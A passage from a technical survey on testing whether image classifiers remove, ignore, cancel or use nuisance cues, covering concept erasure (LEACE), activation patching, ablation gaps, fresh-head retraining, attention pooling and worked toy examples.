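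The same paper introduces least-squares concept erasure, also called LEACE, which requires no probes. It uses the fact that the following three statements are equivalent:

- Every value of the cue has the same average activations.
- No activation has any covariance with the cue.
- No linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a probe that ignores the activations, for any loss that is convex in the probe's scores, as the usual one is.

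If red and blue images have the same average activations, the probe also gives them the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on the images of each colour is at least the loss it would have at that average score. The probe can therefore do no better than to give every image that score.

LEACE produces equal averages with the edit

h̃ = h − S⁺ Q S (h − m)

where m is the average of h. The matrix S whitens the activations, which means that it gives them equal variance in every direction. Q keeps only the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the cue, and S⁺ undoes the whitening. Among all linear edits with a constant term that meet the condition, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For K colours it removes at most K − 1 directions. With 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, not 360.

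Ordinary projection along the difference between two averages is a special case of LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves a matching result for steering, which edits a generative model's activations along a chosen direction. Steering that deletes a concept is the same as LEACE if the activations have mean zero, unit variance and no correlations.

The guarantee covers a probe's loss but not every use of a linear score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that scores can still rank images by the cue when each group has the same average score. Suppose four red birds score 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction, and four blue birds all score 0. Both averages are 0, yet the red bird scores higher in three quarters of the red-blue pairs.

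### Exchanging activations between two versions of an image

Erasure compares different images, which usually differ in more than the cue. Activation exchange, also known as activation patching, compares an image x with a recoloured copy t(x). It inserts some of the copy's activations into the original's:

h̃ = h(x) + M [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

The matrix M selects what to exchange, for example certain channels or a single direction. If M selects everything, the output is just the network's output for the recoloured image, so only a partial exchange gives new information. At the last layer, the lead of class i over class j changes by

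(w_i − w_j) · M [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

Because the head is linear, the effects of swapping the features one at a time add up exactly to the effect of recolouring the image.

When recolouring an image leaves the scores unchanged, swapping some of the features between the two versions can show whether the extractor has removed colour or the head cancels it. If the extractor removed colour, both versions have the same features, so swapping them has no effect. If the head cancels opposing changes in the features, swapping only some of them disrupts the cancellation and changes the scores. If the head gives zero weight to the features that change, no swap affects the scores, but comparing the two sets of features directly shows that they differ.

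The same result means less at an early layer, because any later layer could be responsible for it:

| Result | At an early layer | At the input to the head |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the cue changes the scores | The rest of the network used something that the edit removed | The head puts weight on something that the edit removed |
| Erasing the cue does not change the scores | The rest of the network ignores the cue, or recovers it from other traces | The head gives the erased directions no net weight, or the features did not vary along them |
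| Recolouring does not change the scores, but a partial exchange does | A later layer or the head cancels the cue | The head cancels the cue |

At the last layer, we can tell from the weights alone whether the head uses a direction u. It doesn't if (w_i − w_j) · u is zero for every pair of classes i and j. Finding a u that represents only colour is harder.

### How erasure can mislead

The direction found for a cue may also carry information about the class. In the earlier example of an extractor that has removed the Waterbirds background completely, the direction joining the averages for water and land separates the two types of bird. Projecting it out makes the averages for the two types of bird equal. The classifier then does much worse and appears to have relied on a background that its features did not contain. LEACE would have the same effect, and by its theorem no head trained in the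 usual way could then learn to tell the birds apart.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a relative of LEACE called SPLINCE, which removes covariance with the cue but preserves covariance with the task label. It can't do both if the cue and the class lie along a single direction, as they do in this example. As with probes, it is better to estimate the direction from balanced images. For this extractor, the two averages would then be the same, leaving nothing to erase.

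The opposite mistake is to leave the cue in place within each class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes averages that are equal across all images from averages that are equal among images with the same label. In the second layer of the four-bird example, the overall averages are already equal, so LEACE would leave the layer unchanged, even though a linear head can still depend on the birds' colour.

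An experiment in *LEACE* seems to show this happening in practice. A classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's features of their written biographies, and gender was the cue to be erased. After erasure, linear probes for gender did no better than chance. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But the gap rose to 0.158 when the researchers trained a new classifier on the erased features. A likely reason is that men and women still differed within professions, which equal overall averages do not rule out.

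Edits can also produce activations that no image would. For example, activations are never negative after ReLU, but projection can make them negative. Such values may disrupt later layers whether or not those layers use the cue. This matters less at the last layer because the head is linear.

The usual control is to delete the same number of random directions. In *LEACE*, this had no measurable effect on the language model LLaMA 13B, whose loss stayed at 0.66 bits per byte of text. Erasing part of speech at every layer raised the loss to 1.84 bits with LEACE and to 3.26 bits with SAL, an older method that does not adjust for correlations between activations. Using only SAL would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relies on part of speech. Random directions are also a weak control, because activations may vary much less along them than along the direction of the cue.

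The choice of erasure method can change where a network seems to use a cue. When the researchers erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Probes predicted part of speech best from earlier layers.

Later layers may make up for what an edit removes. Shu cites studies of language models in which later components partly replaced the function of deleted ones. An edit at an early layer can therefore have a small effect even if the network depends on what was removed. The head cannot compensate in this way, because its weights are fixed and it receives only the edited features.

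A linear eraser leaves nonlinear traces of what it removes, and the next layer may make them linearly detectable again. For this reason, the language-model experiment erased part of speech from each layer in turn, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier ones had already changed. Researchers have also tried nonlinear erasers, but one designed against one family of nonlinear probes does not reliably work against another. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting against all nonlinear probes without damaging the features is computationally infeasible without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated.

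### The ablation gap

Deng and colleagues use projection to measure how much a classifier depends on a cue. They project out the direction that joins the average features of images with and without the cue, keep the original head, and record the drop in accuracy for each set of images:

drop = accuracy before − accuracy after

The ablation gap is the absolute difference between the two drops:

gap = | drop with the cue − drop without the cue |

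The largest gap highlighted on CelebA was 55.5 points, for the cue of being male, in a network trained with JTT (Just Train Twice), which gives extra weight to images that an earlier network misclassified. Because the gap is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the direction was helping the classifier or interfering with it. The gap would be 55.5 points if projection lowered accuracy by 50 points for men and raised it by 5.5 for women, in which case the direction would have been helping the classifier with men. It would also be 55.5 points if projection raised accuracy by 50 points for men and lowered it by 5.5 for women, in which case the direction would have been interfering with the classification of men. If projection lowered accuracy by 30 points for both groups, the gap would be zero, however much the classifier had relied on the direction.

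Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish use from interference, since they plotted only the unsigned gap. Reporting the two drops separately would help, but it would not prove that the classifier uses gender, because the direction also reflects the different rates of blond hair among men and women. Their formula also removes the average level along the direction, which shifts every image's scores by a fixed amount and can change accuracy by itself.

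In another test, they added a watermark to about half of the ImageNet training images. The ablation gap was 0.161 with standard training and 0.001 with their penalty on differences between average features. The penalty acts on the same kind of averages that define the projected direction, so the smaller gap is not independent evidence that the watermark has disappeared from the features.

### Background traces in separate blocks of channels

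Shu tested whether information about the background is confined to a few channels. The edits mixed a natural texture into the backgrounds of bird photographs at a strength of 5%, leaving every pixel of the bird unchanged. Shu divided a layer's channels into four fixed blocks, then estimated the layer's response to the edit along 16 directions chosen on other images, first from the channels in one block and then from all the remaining channels. Before making these estimates, Shu subtracted the average response to each pair of textures to leave only the part specific to the image.

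If only one block carried the background, the two estimates would have little in common. In fact they agreed much better when they came from the same photograph than when they came from different photographs with the same texture edit. Across 1,024 images, the advantage in cosine similarity (which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones) was:

| Layer | Advantage for the same photograph | Share of the response within the 16 directions |
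|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, third stage | 0.56 to 0.60 | 42% |
| ResNet-18, start of the fourth stage | 0.40 to 0.42 | 14% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), block 6 | 0.87 to 0.88 | 49% |

Every block passed the test in all three layers, so deleting any one block would leave traces of the background in the others. But the test covers only part of the response, especially in the deepest ResNet-18 layer.

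Shu measured how the features just before ResNet-18's head respond to the edit, and calculated the average direction of this response across images for each pair of textures. On new images, this direction accounted for only 1.5% of the squared response on average. Projecting it out would leave almost all of the edit's effect, because each photograph's features move in a largely different direction.

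In one test involving colour, Shu tinted a small patch of background in pet photographs either warm or cool, and trained a linear probe on each of four blocks of channels to identify the tint. The probes were right for 56% to 61% of 442 images, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier batch of 64 images had shown no clear effect. A faint tint therefore leaves a weak but detectable trace in separate blocks of channels.

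### Partial cancellation at the head

If the background reaches the features, the head may still cancel some of its effect. Let Δφ_k be the change that an edit makes to feature k, and w_k the head's weight on that feature for the class the network originally chose. The feature contributes t_k = w_k Δφ_k to the change in the score. Shu measures cancellation with the ratio

R = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_K)² / (t₁² + t₂² + … + t_K²)

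R is 0 if the contributions cancel completely, and it would average 1 if their signs were random. Values above 1 mean that the contributions mostly reinforce one another. For example, contributions of 3 and −2 give 1/13, or about 0.08, while 3 and 2 give 25/13, or about 1.9.

Shu applied this to a ResNet-18 trained to recognise pet breeds, whose head receives 512 features. Four edits based on other photographs changed either the animal or its background. Summing the contributions of positively and negatively weighted features separately gives two numbers for each edit. Over 444 photographs, the two-group ratio averaged 0.906 for background edits and 1.089 for edits to the animal. In a separate set of 128 photographs, the averages were 0.858 and 1.122.

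The positive and negative groups therefore partly cancelled the background and reinforced the animal. Only the background edits showed net cancellation, although grouping by the sign of the weight makes some cancellation likely for both kinds of edit, since any edit that raises most features will push the two groups in opposite directions. The effect was small, as the squared net effect of the background was 0.906 times the sum of the two groups' squared effects, whereas it would be zero if the head were invariant to the background.

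The ratio also depends on the grouping. With all 512 features counted separately, the average for background edits was 9.263, which looks like strong reinforcement. The two results are compatible because

R for single features = 1 + (terms within groups) + (terms between groups)

Features in the same group mostly moved the score in the same direction (the average within-group term was +9.200), while the two groups tended to move it in opposite directions (the average between-group term was −0.937). In 248 of the 444 photographs, the two-group ratio was below 1 and the 512-feature ratio was above 1 for the same edits. The claim that a head "cancels" the background is therefore incomplete unless the groups are specified.

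A classifier with a low ratio is not necessarily robust either. When Shu heavily blurred the pet photographs, the two-group ratio for the background fell from 0.906 to 0.619, but accuracy also fell, from 87.6% to 25.9%. The background's net effect on the score, measured as squared change, rose from 0.00351 to 0.00559 because the individual contributions grew by more than the extra cancellation removed.

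### Cancellation in the later layers

Shu also looked for cancellation inside the extractor. This test added a vector of fixed length to the activations of an intermediate layer, either in the direction of the response to a background texture or in a random direction. It then split the effect on the difference between two class scores according to the route it took through the later layers, such as through a ResNet's convolutions or around them by way of shortcut connections. With four routes in place of single features, the ratios for 1,024 bird photographs were:

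| Network | Background texture | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.158 | 1.133 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.754 | 1.377 |
| Swin-T (a transformer) | 1.113 | 0.992 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.284 | 0.277 |

Only ViT-B/16 showed strong cancellation, and it cancelled random disturbances about as much. The difference between texture and random directions was 0.006 (95% interval −0.004 to 0.017), so this is not evidence that the network had learned to cancel backgrounds in particular. In ResNet-50 and Swin-T, background effects reinforced one another more than the effects of random directions did.

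### The same units and two pairs of classes

In the experiment closest to activation exchange, Shu weakened the response of chosen units in ViT-B/16 to a background edit. For a group of units G, the edited activations were

h_G(edited) − λ [h_G(edited) − h_G(original)]

Setting λ = 1 would put the original photograph's activations back into the group. Shu used λ = 0.1, which removes a tenth of the group's response and keeps the activations close to their normal range.

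If the group passes the background's effect on, weakening its response should reduce the effect on the scores. If the group opposes the effect, weakening it should make the effect larger. On separate images, Shu selected two groups of 384 units in the tenth of the network's twelve blocks. Group A seemed to oppose the background's effect on the score difference between American coot and brambling, and group B did so for black swan and ruffed grouse. The average changes in the size of the background's effect on 264 new photographs, in hundred-thousandths of a point of score, were:

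| Group weakened | Coot against brambling | Black swan against ruffed grouse |
|---|---|---|
| A | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| B | −7.64 | +40.50 |

Weakening the units in group A raised the background's effect on one pair of classes and lowered it on the other, although both differences came from the same run of the network. Weakening group B had the opposite effect. The same units can therefore suppress a nuisance cue for one decision and pass it on for another, so a classifier may be nearly invariant to a background for some pairs of classes and sensitive to it for others.

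These are averages of very small effects. Group A's pattern appeared in 97 of the 264 photographs and group B's in 115. The units are also two blocks before the end of the network, so the later blocks may do some of the cancelling before the head does.

A further test with ResNet-18 is consistent with these results. Shu applied one background change and compared its effect on pairs drawn from the same eight bird species. Allowing for the effect of random directions, the change affected differences between species from different habitats more than differences between species that share a habitat, as we would expect if the network uses scenery where it helps to tell species apart.

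The results with ViT-B/16 depended heavily on how Shu chose the units. An earlier test at block 6 used groups of 384 neighbouring units. Weakening the group that seemed to oppose the background had no clear effect, with an average change of 0.46 and a 95% interval from −0.34 to 1.24. Weakening 384 scattered units, chosen for their effect on other images, produced a change of 30.86 on the same photographs. None of these networks had adversarial or group-robust training, so the experiments show how ordinary classifiers can partly cancel a background but not whether robust ones cancel more of it.

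## What training a new head on frozen features shows

The edits in the last section keep the original head and change the features that reach it. Researchers can also do the reverse, by freezing the extractor and training a fresh head. Robustness that disappears along with the old head must have depended on that head's weights. The outcome varies greatly with the data for the fresh head, so there are really three tests:

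| Training images | What the fresh head predicts | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | The label | Can a linear head read the core feature? |
| Original, biased | The label | Does a new head avoid the cue even when the cue helps in training? |
| Preferably balanced | The cue | Can a linear head read the cue? |

Deep feature reweighting uses the balanced version, in which a high score doesn't show that the cue is gone from the features. In the biased version, using the cue helps the head fit its training data, so high worst-group accuracy is better evidence that the extractor has weakened the cue. The last version is an ordinary linear probe and has the usual weaknesses of one.

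Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) give a more formal scheme for images from several sources, or domains, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*. They compare the errors of the network's own head and a head fitted to the training and new domains together, measuring both on the new domains. The difference is the error a better head could have avoided. They also train a classifier of the same form as the head to tell the domains apart.

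They conclude that a classifier doesn't need domain-invariant features to work on new domains, because its head can ignore differences between domains. Invariance also isn't enough, since two domains can have the same overall distribution of features even when ducks in one have the same features as sparrows in the other. On coloured digits, most of the methods they tested made the features invariant across the training domains but not across new ones.

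### Why a new head picks up a cue

According to *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), earlier work showed that a linear classifier trained for a limited time on biased data still depends partly on the nuisance cue, even if the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

How strongly it depends on the cue is partly a matter of scale. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse a head with a penalty of τ times the sum of its squared weights. Let λ_k be the variance of the features along direction k, with the directions chosen to be uncorrelated, and let v_k be the amount of variation in the score that comes from that direction. The penalty is then

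τ Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

If the core feature has a variance of 1 and the cue a variance of 25, producing one unit of variation in the score incurs a penalty of τ through the core feature but only 0.04τ through the cue. The head therefore relies more on the cue. It still does so as the penalty shrinks towards zero, provided that a linear head can classify all the training examples correctly.

Whitening the features removes this preference by making these variances equal. Holstege and colleagues simulated data in which the cue agreed with the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples and had five times the scale of the core feature. After whitening, a head trained on this data reached nearly perfect worst-group accuracy, as long as there were fewer irrelevant features than examples. Without whitening, the head relied more on the cue and did worse.

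Whitening can greatly change a biased head's score, but because it is reversible, it doesn't change the information the features contain about the cue. Hill and colleagues found that retrained heads approach their final, maximum-margin solution extremely slowly, so in practice the result also depends on when training stops.

### Replacing the head on CelebA

Deng and colleagues ran all three tests on ResNet-18 extractors from CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the nuisance cue is gender. The figures, in per cent, are averages of three runs. The first three columns give worst-group accuracy, and the last gives the plain accuracy of a linear probe for gender:

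| Training of the extractor | Own head | Fresh head, biased data | Fresh head, balanced data | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.9 | 40.0 | 83.3 | 93.2 |
| JTT | 81.1 | 36.5 | 81.3 | 93.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 40.7 | 81.3 | 92.5 |

The Group DRO classifier lost 45.6 points when its head was replaced with one trained on biased data, and ended up level with standard training. The standard classifier lost only 3.9 points in the same procedure, so training a new head does little damage by itself. Heads trained on balanced data could predict hair colour about as well from the Group DRO features as from the standard ones. Group DRO's robustness on CelebA therefore seems to have depended largely on the weights in its original head.

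This agrees with the balanced-head results of Izmailov and colleagues and with *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022). In that paper's comparison of feature extractors, standard training gave better features for a new head than reweighting or Group DRO did. On most datasets, applying Group DRO to the last layer alone also worked better than applying it to the whole network.

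The gender probe's 92.5% accuracy can't come from hair colour alone. Women outnumber men among both the dark-haired and the blond portraits in CelebA, so a probe given only the hair-colour class could do no better than always predicting "woman", which is correct for about 60% of the portraits.

However, one reason for caution about the 40.7% figure is that the biased and balanced heads differ in more than the balance of their data, as Deng and colleagues point out. They trained the biased heads on the original training images with stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small steps on random batches. They trained the balanced heads on validation images with L-BFGS, which also estimates how the slope of the loss changes.

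The extractor had already trained on the first set of images but not on the second. This difference matters because Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly better results when they trained new heads on held-out images than when they reused training images. Still, group balance is probably the main reason for the gap. Hill and colleagues found no gain over standard training when their held-out data had the same group balance as the training set, and large gains when the groups were better balanced.

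Class imbalance complicates the result further. Only about 15% of CelebA's training portraits show blond hair, so a head trained on them tends to predict "dark" and may misclassify many blond people of either gender. If the features contained no trace of gender, blond men and blond women would be misclassified at the same rate. Deng and colleagues report only the worst group's accuracy for the new heads, so the gap between blond men and blond women is unknown.

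They also warn that the drop does not prove that Group DRO's original head used gender or cancelled it, because the new head differs from the old one in all its weights, including those on hair colour. The test does show that using the Group DRO extractor is not enough to make a head robust.

### Pulling group averages together

Deng and colleagues then tried to change the extractor itself. They added a penalty on the distance between the average features of men and women with the same hair colour:

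usual loss + λ × (1/C) Σ_c ‖μ(c, men) − μ(c, women)‖² / d

Here μ(c, men) is the average for men in class c, C is the number of classes and d is the number of features. The weight λ was 20 for most methods and 1 for JTT. Unlike the usual loss, this term acts directly on the features, so changing the head cannot reduce it.

The method computes its averages from small batches, which is a problem for rare groups. Only about three in ten ordinary random batches of 128 CelebA images contain two or more blond men. When a batch has fewer than two, the method uses a stored average for blond men, and the penalty can move only the features of the blond women in that batch.

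The effects on the biased-head test and the gender probe were:

| Training of the extractor | Biased head, without → with penalty | Gender probe, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.0 → 44.6 | 93.2 → 80.0 |
| Standard, separate runs for deep feature reweighting | 42.2 → 44.4 | 91.9 → 67.5 |
| JTT | 36.5 → 42.2 | 93.4 → 86.6 |
| Group DRO | 40.7 → 64.1 | 92.5 → 72.2 |

With Group DRO, the penalty raised the biased head's score by 23.4 points to 64.1%, so the extractor had become more resistant to a biased head. That score is still far below the 88.0% that the classifier reached with its own head. The balanced head's score rose from 81.3% to 84.4%, but the three runs with the penalty varied too much for this rise to be meaningful.

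Making gender hard to read from the features is evidently not enough to make a biased head robust. In the separate standard runs, the penalty made gender much harder to read, even harder than in the Group DRO extractor, yet the biased head gained only 2.2 points.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula that helps to explain this. In the usual case, where the head leans on the cue, the error in the worst group is

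Φ( ½ a_n m_n − ½ a_c m_c )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m_n is the size of the difference between groups with the same label, and a_n measures how closely the head's weights line up with that difference. m_c and a_c are the same measures for the difference between classes. If a_c m_c is 3 and a_n m_n is 1, the error is about 16%, compared with about 7% without the cue's term.

The cue's term vanishes if either m_n or a_n is zero. The extractor determines m_n, which Deng and colleagues' penalty shrinks, while a_n also depends on the head and can rise sharply when a new head replaces the old one. Results also depend on the class difference, so two extractors that encode gender equally weakly can still give different results.

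Park and colleagues train with a penalty on the product a_n m_n and a reward for a_c m_c. On digits whose colour was correlated with the label at a strength of 99%, their method reached 56.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 38.7% for Group DRO. Because the penalty is on the product, we can't tell from this gain whether the extractor encoded less colour or the head relied on it less.

### Why equal averages are not erasure

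The penalty left gender readable in the Group DRO extractor even though the measured distance between men and women fell to 0.000. Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways, as in the four-bird example. The averages here may not have been equal either, because the measure divides the squared distance by the number of features, so a small difference could round to 0.000.

A ResNet-18 has 512 features. A value of 0.0004, which rounds to 0.000, still allows a distance between the two averages of

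√(512 × 0.0004) ≈ 0.45

If the features of each gender follow a bell curve along that line with a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold halfway between the averages would classify about 87% of people correctly. A small difference can be easy to detect if little else varies in the same direction. A biased head with limited training may also rely on it less, for the reason Holstege and colleagues give. The rise to 64.1% could therefore come partly from a smaller scale rather than from lost information.

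The resistance also did not last once the extractor could change. When Deng and colleagues continued standard training of the whole network on the biased data for 30 epochs, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 42.6% for Group DRO, and from 88.0% to 44.4% for Group DRO with the penalty.

The penalty also affected attributes other than gender. In the Group DRO extractor, probe accuracy fell from 88.4% to 67.8% for lipstick and from 85.5% to 70.2% for heavy makeup, both of which are strongly correlated with gender in CelebA. A later task that needed these attributes would perform worse.

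### Average pooling between the last feature map and the head

All these tests start from the features φ(x). In many convolutional networks, the last convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each channel, called a feature map, and the network then averages each grid into one number. With A(p) for the activations at position p and P positions in all, the class scores are

W φ(x) + b = (1/P) Σ_p [ W A(p) + b ]

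The head in effect scores every position with the same weights and averages the results, so it cannot give the bird's position more weight than the background's. Suppose the bird and background cover equal areas, and one channel has a value of 4 over the bird and 2 over the background. In another image, the values are reversed. The channel averages 3 in both cases, so the head can distinguish the images only by using other channels.

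Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, argue that this averaging mixes core and nuisance information that was still separate. They used a ten-class version of Dominoes, with digits on top and photographed objects below. The digit matched the object's class in 95% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, then replaced one half of each image at a time with the same half of another image and measured how much the output changed. The object's share of the effect is

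object effect / (object effect + digit effect)

averaged over images. They also computed this share inside the network. For whole channels it was often near 50%, but at single positions within a channel it was usually close to 0% or 100%. The two kinds of information shared channels but sat in different places.

Next they replaced average pooling with an attention module, which calculates a weight for each position from the activations themselves. They kept the convolutional layers frozen and trained the module and a new head on 1,000 balanced images. For comparison, they retrained other parts of the network on the same kind of data:

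| Parts trained on balanced data | Object's share of the effect on the output |
|---|---|
| None (standard network) | 69.9% |
| Head | 81.6% |
| Head and an extra layer before it | 83.0% |
| Head and last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Head and attention pooling | 95.2% |
| Head and attention pooling, to predict the digit | 6.1% |

A network trained on images with unrelated digits scored 95.6%, so attention pooling removed almost all of the digit's excess influence. Extra capacity probably doesn't explain this, because retraining the last convolutional layer involved far more parameters and helped less. But accuracy improved only modestly. On images where the digit did not match the class, accuracy was 67.5% for the standard network, 75.6% with a new head and 79.0% with attention pooling. Across six datasets, attention pooling beat a new head alone by 1.2 to 4.0 points.

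Dominoes separates the two halves unusually cleanly. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, trained networks to name 200 bird species from ordinary photographs and tested them on Waterbirds, which shows the same species on different backgrounds. They either blanked out the background in the image or set the background positions in the last feature map to zero before pooling. The accuracies on the new backgrounds were:

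| Network | No masking | Masked in the last feature map | Masked in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, only the head trained | 66.0% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ViT-B, only the head trained | 76.6% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B, all layers trained | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B, all layers trained | 68.4% | 74.8% | 88.8% |

In the frozen ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, masking just before pooling gained 12.0 points, compared with 14.1 from masking the image, which supports Chew and Wang. In the frozen vision transformer, masking before pooling gained nothing, probably because a transformer's patches exchange information, so the features at positions over the bird already contained information about the background.

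When all the layers of ConvNeXt were trained on the bird photographs, the late mask achieved only 2.2 of a possible 10.8 points. Even in a convolutional network, each position in the last feature map depends on many pixels, and *HM* (2022) notes that a single position can contain information about both the object and the background. Average pooling is therefore only one of the places where object and background information mix, and in some networks most of the mixing happens earlier.

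Dividing a classifier into an extractor and a head hides the role of pooling, which comes before the final linear layer and so counts as part of the extractor. After Chew and Wang's change, the pooled features mostly reflected the object, which by that definition is close to extractor-level invariance. Yet the convolutional layers were unchanged and still carried the digit, as the 6.1% in the last row of their results shows. A new linear head would recover little of the digit from the pooled features, but new pooling and a new head together could recover it. Anyone claiming that an extractor has removed a cue should therefore specify whether they mean the feature map or the pooled features.

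Whether attention pooling helps also depends on the kind of cue. On coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, Chew and Wang found that it did only about as well as a new head alone. Attention pooling chooses which positions to use, so it can reduce the influence of a coloured background but cannot separate a bird's shape from the colour of its plumage.

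## Four small classifiers put through every test

A classifier simple enough to solve by hand makes it possible to compare what each test reports with what the classifier really does. Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the colour c be +1 for a red bird and −1 for a blue one. All four combinations are equally common in the test images. Everything else that varies between photographs comes down to two independent random numbers, n₁ and n₂, which follow bell curves centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A positive score means "waterbird". The four classifiers are:

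| | Features | Head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | y + n₁, n₂ | 1, 0 | y + n₁ |
| B | y + n₁, c + n₂ | 1, 0 | y + n₁ |
| C | y + n₁, c + n₂, c + n₂ | 1, 1, −1 | y + n₁ |
| D | y + n₁, c + n₂ | 1, 0.5 | y + 0.5c + n₁ + 0.5n₂ |

Classifier A's extractor removes colour. B's features contain colour, but its head gives colour no weight. C has two identical colour features, and its head cancels one against the other. D uses colour.

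### Working out the results

Most of the results come from one formula. If the score is (y + n₁) + w(c + n₂), its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5√(1 + w²), and the accuracy is

Φ( (1 + w) / (0.5√(1 + w²)) ) when colour agrees with the label

Φ( (1 − w) / (0.5√(1 + w²)) ) when it does not

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and "agrees" means a red waterbird or a blue landbird. A, B and C have w = 0, so they score Φ(2), or 97.7%, whatever the colour. D has w = 0.5 and scores Φ(2.68) = 99.6% when colour agrees and Φ(0.89) = 81.4% when it does not.

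Recolouring a bird flips c and leaves the noise unchanged. No features change in A, one feature changes by 2 in B and D, and two features each change by 2 in C. Dividing the size of this change by the typical (root-mean-square) distance between two random images gives 2/√5 = 0.89 for B and D and √8/√7.5 = 1.03 for C. The score changes only in D, by 1.

A linear probe trained on balanced images can predict colour from the sign of c + n₂ with Φ(2) = 97.7% accuracy. Because A has no such feature, a probe on A does no better than chance.

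Erasing the whole colour subspace removes the second feature in B and D and both colour features in C. The scores of B and C stay the same, but D's w drops to 0 and its accuracy becomes 97.7% for both groups. Deleting only C's third feature leaves y + n₁ + c + n₂, so w = 1. Accuracy is then Φ(2.83) = 99.8% when colour agrees and exactly 50% when it does not. Deleting C's second feature instead would swap those two figures.

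For the fresh head, suppose colour agrees with the label in 95% of the training images. A linear discriminant is a head that we can calculate directly:

weights = Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average features of waterbirds and landbirds, and Σ is the covariance of the features within a class. In B and D the two features are uncorrelated within a class, so each weight is the difference between the class averages divided by the within-class variance:

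- The label feature averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, with a variance of 0.25. Its weight is 2/0.25 = 8.
- The colour feature averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for waterbirds and −0.9 for landbirds. Its variance is (1 − 0.9²) + 0.25 = 0.44, so its weight is 1.8/0.44 = 4.09.

Only the ratio matters, so w = 4.09/8 = 0.511. Worst-group accuracy is Φ(0.489/0.562) = Φ(0.870), or about 80.8%. C's two colour features are identical, so Σ has no ordinary inverse, but the pseudoinverse gives the same result by splitting the same total weight equally between them. In A, the second feature has the same average in both classes, so it gets no weight and worst-group accuracy stays at 97.7%.

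In the table, a pair of figures gives accuracy when colour agrees with the label and when it does not:

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, own head | 97.7 / 97.7 | 97.7 / 97.7 | 97.7 / 97.7 | 99.6 / 81.4 |
| Relative change in features on recolouring | 0 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| Change in score on recolouring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear colour probe, balanced images | 50 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
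| Colour subspace erased | 97.7 / 97.7 | 97.7 / 97.7 | 97.7 / 97.7 | 97.7 / 97.7 |
| Last feature deleted | 97.7 / 97.7 | 97.7 / 97.7 | 99.8 / 50.0 | 97.7 / 97.7 |
| Fresh head, balanced data, worst group | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Fresh head, biased data, worst group | 97.7 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| What happens to colour | Removed | Disregarded | Cancelled | Used |

No single test separates all four classifiers. The output alone identifies D. Among the other three, only A's features stay the same when the bird is recoloured, and the probe and the biased fresh head also distinguish A from B and C. B and C differ only when part of the colour information is deleted. The balanced fresh head gives the same result for all four, so it cannot help locate the invariance.

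Erasure raises D's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7% on both red and blue birds, so the ablation gap that Deng and colleagues use would be zero for D, even though D uses colour.

### Disregard and cancellation

B and C differ less fundamentally than the table suggests. C's two colour features can be replaced with their sum and their difference. The sum carries all the colour and has zero weight in the score, while the difference has a weight of 1 but is always zero. Described this way, C disregards colour just as B does. Whether a head "cancels" a cue therefore depends on which channels the network has. The distinction still matters to anyone who plans to delete channels to make a network smaller, because deleting C's third feature makes the difference between its colour features non-zero, which no image does.

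The reverse mistake is possible with B. Replacing a blue bird's feature value along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the red version's value raises the score by 1, although recolouring the whole bird leaves the score unchanged. Swapping along the perpendicular direction lowers the score by 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole, approximately for networks in general and exactly for a linear head like this one. In their tests on fourteen language models, a popular method for learning which direction to swap found directions that, in almost all tasks, moved the answer further than swapping the whole state did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it no longer rewarded a larger effect.

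*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an earlier case of the same kind. It combines two directions. The first changes with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but never changes. Swapping along the combination has the same effect as swapping the feature that carries the signal. In B, the label feature corresponds to the second direction, since recolouring doesn't change it.

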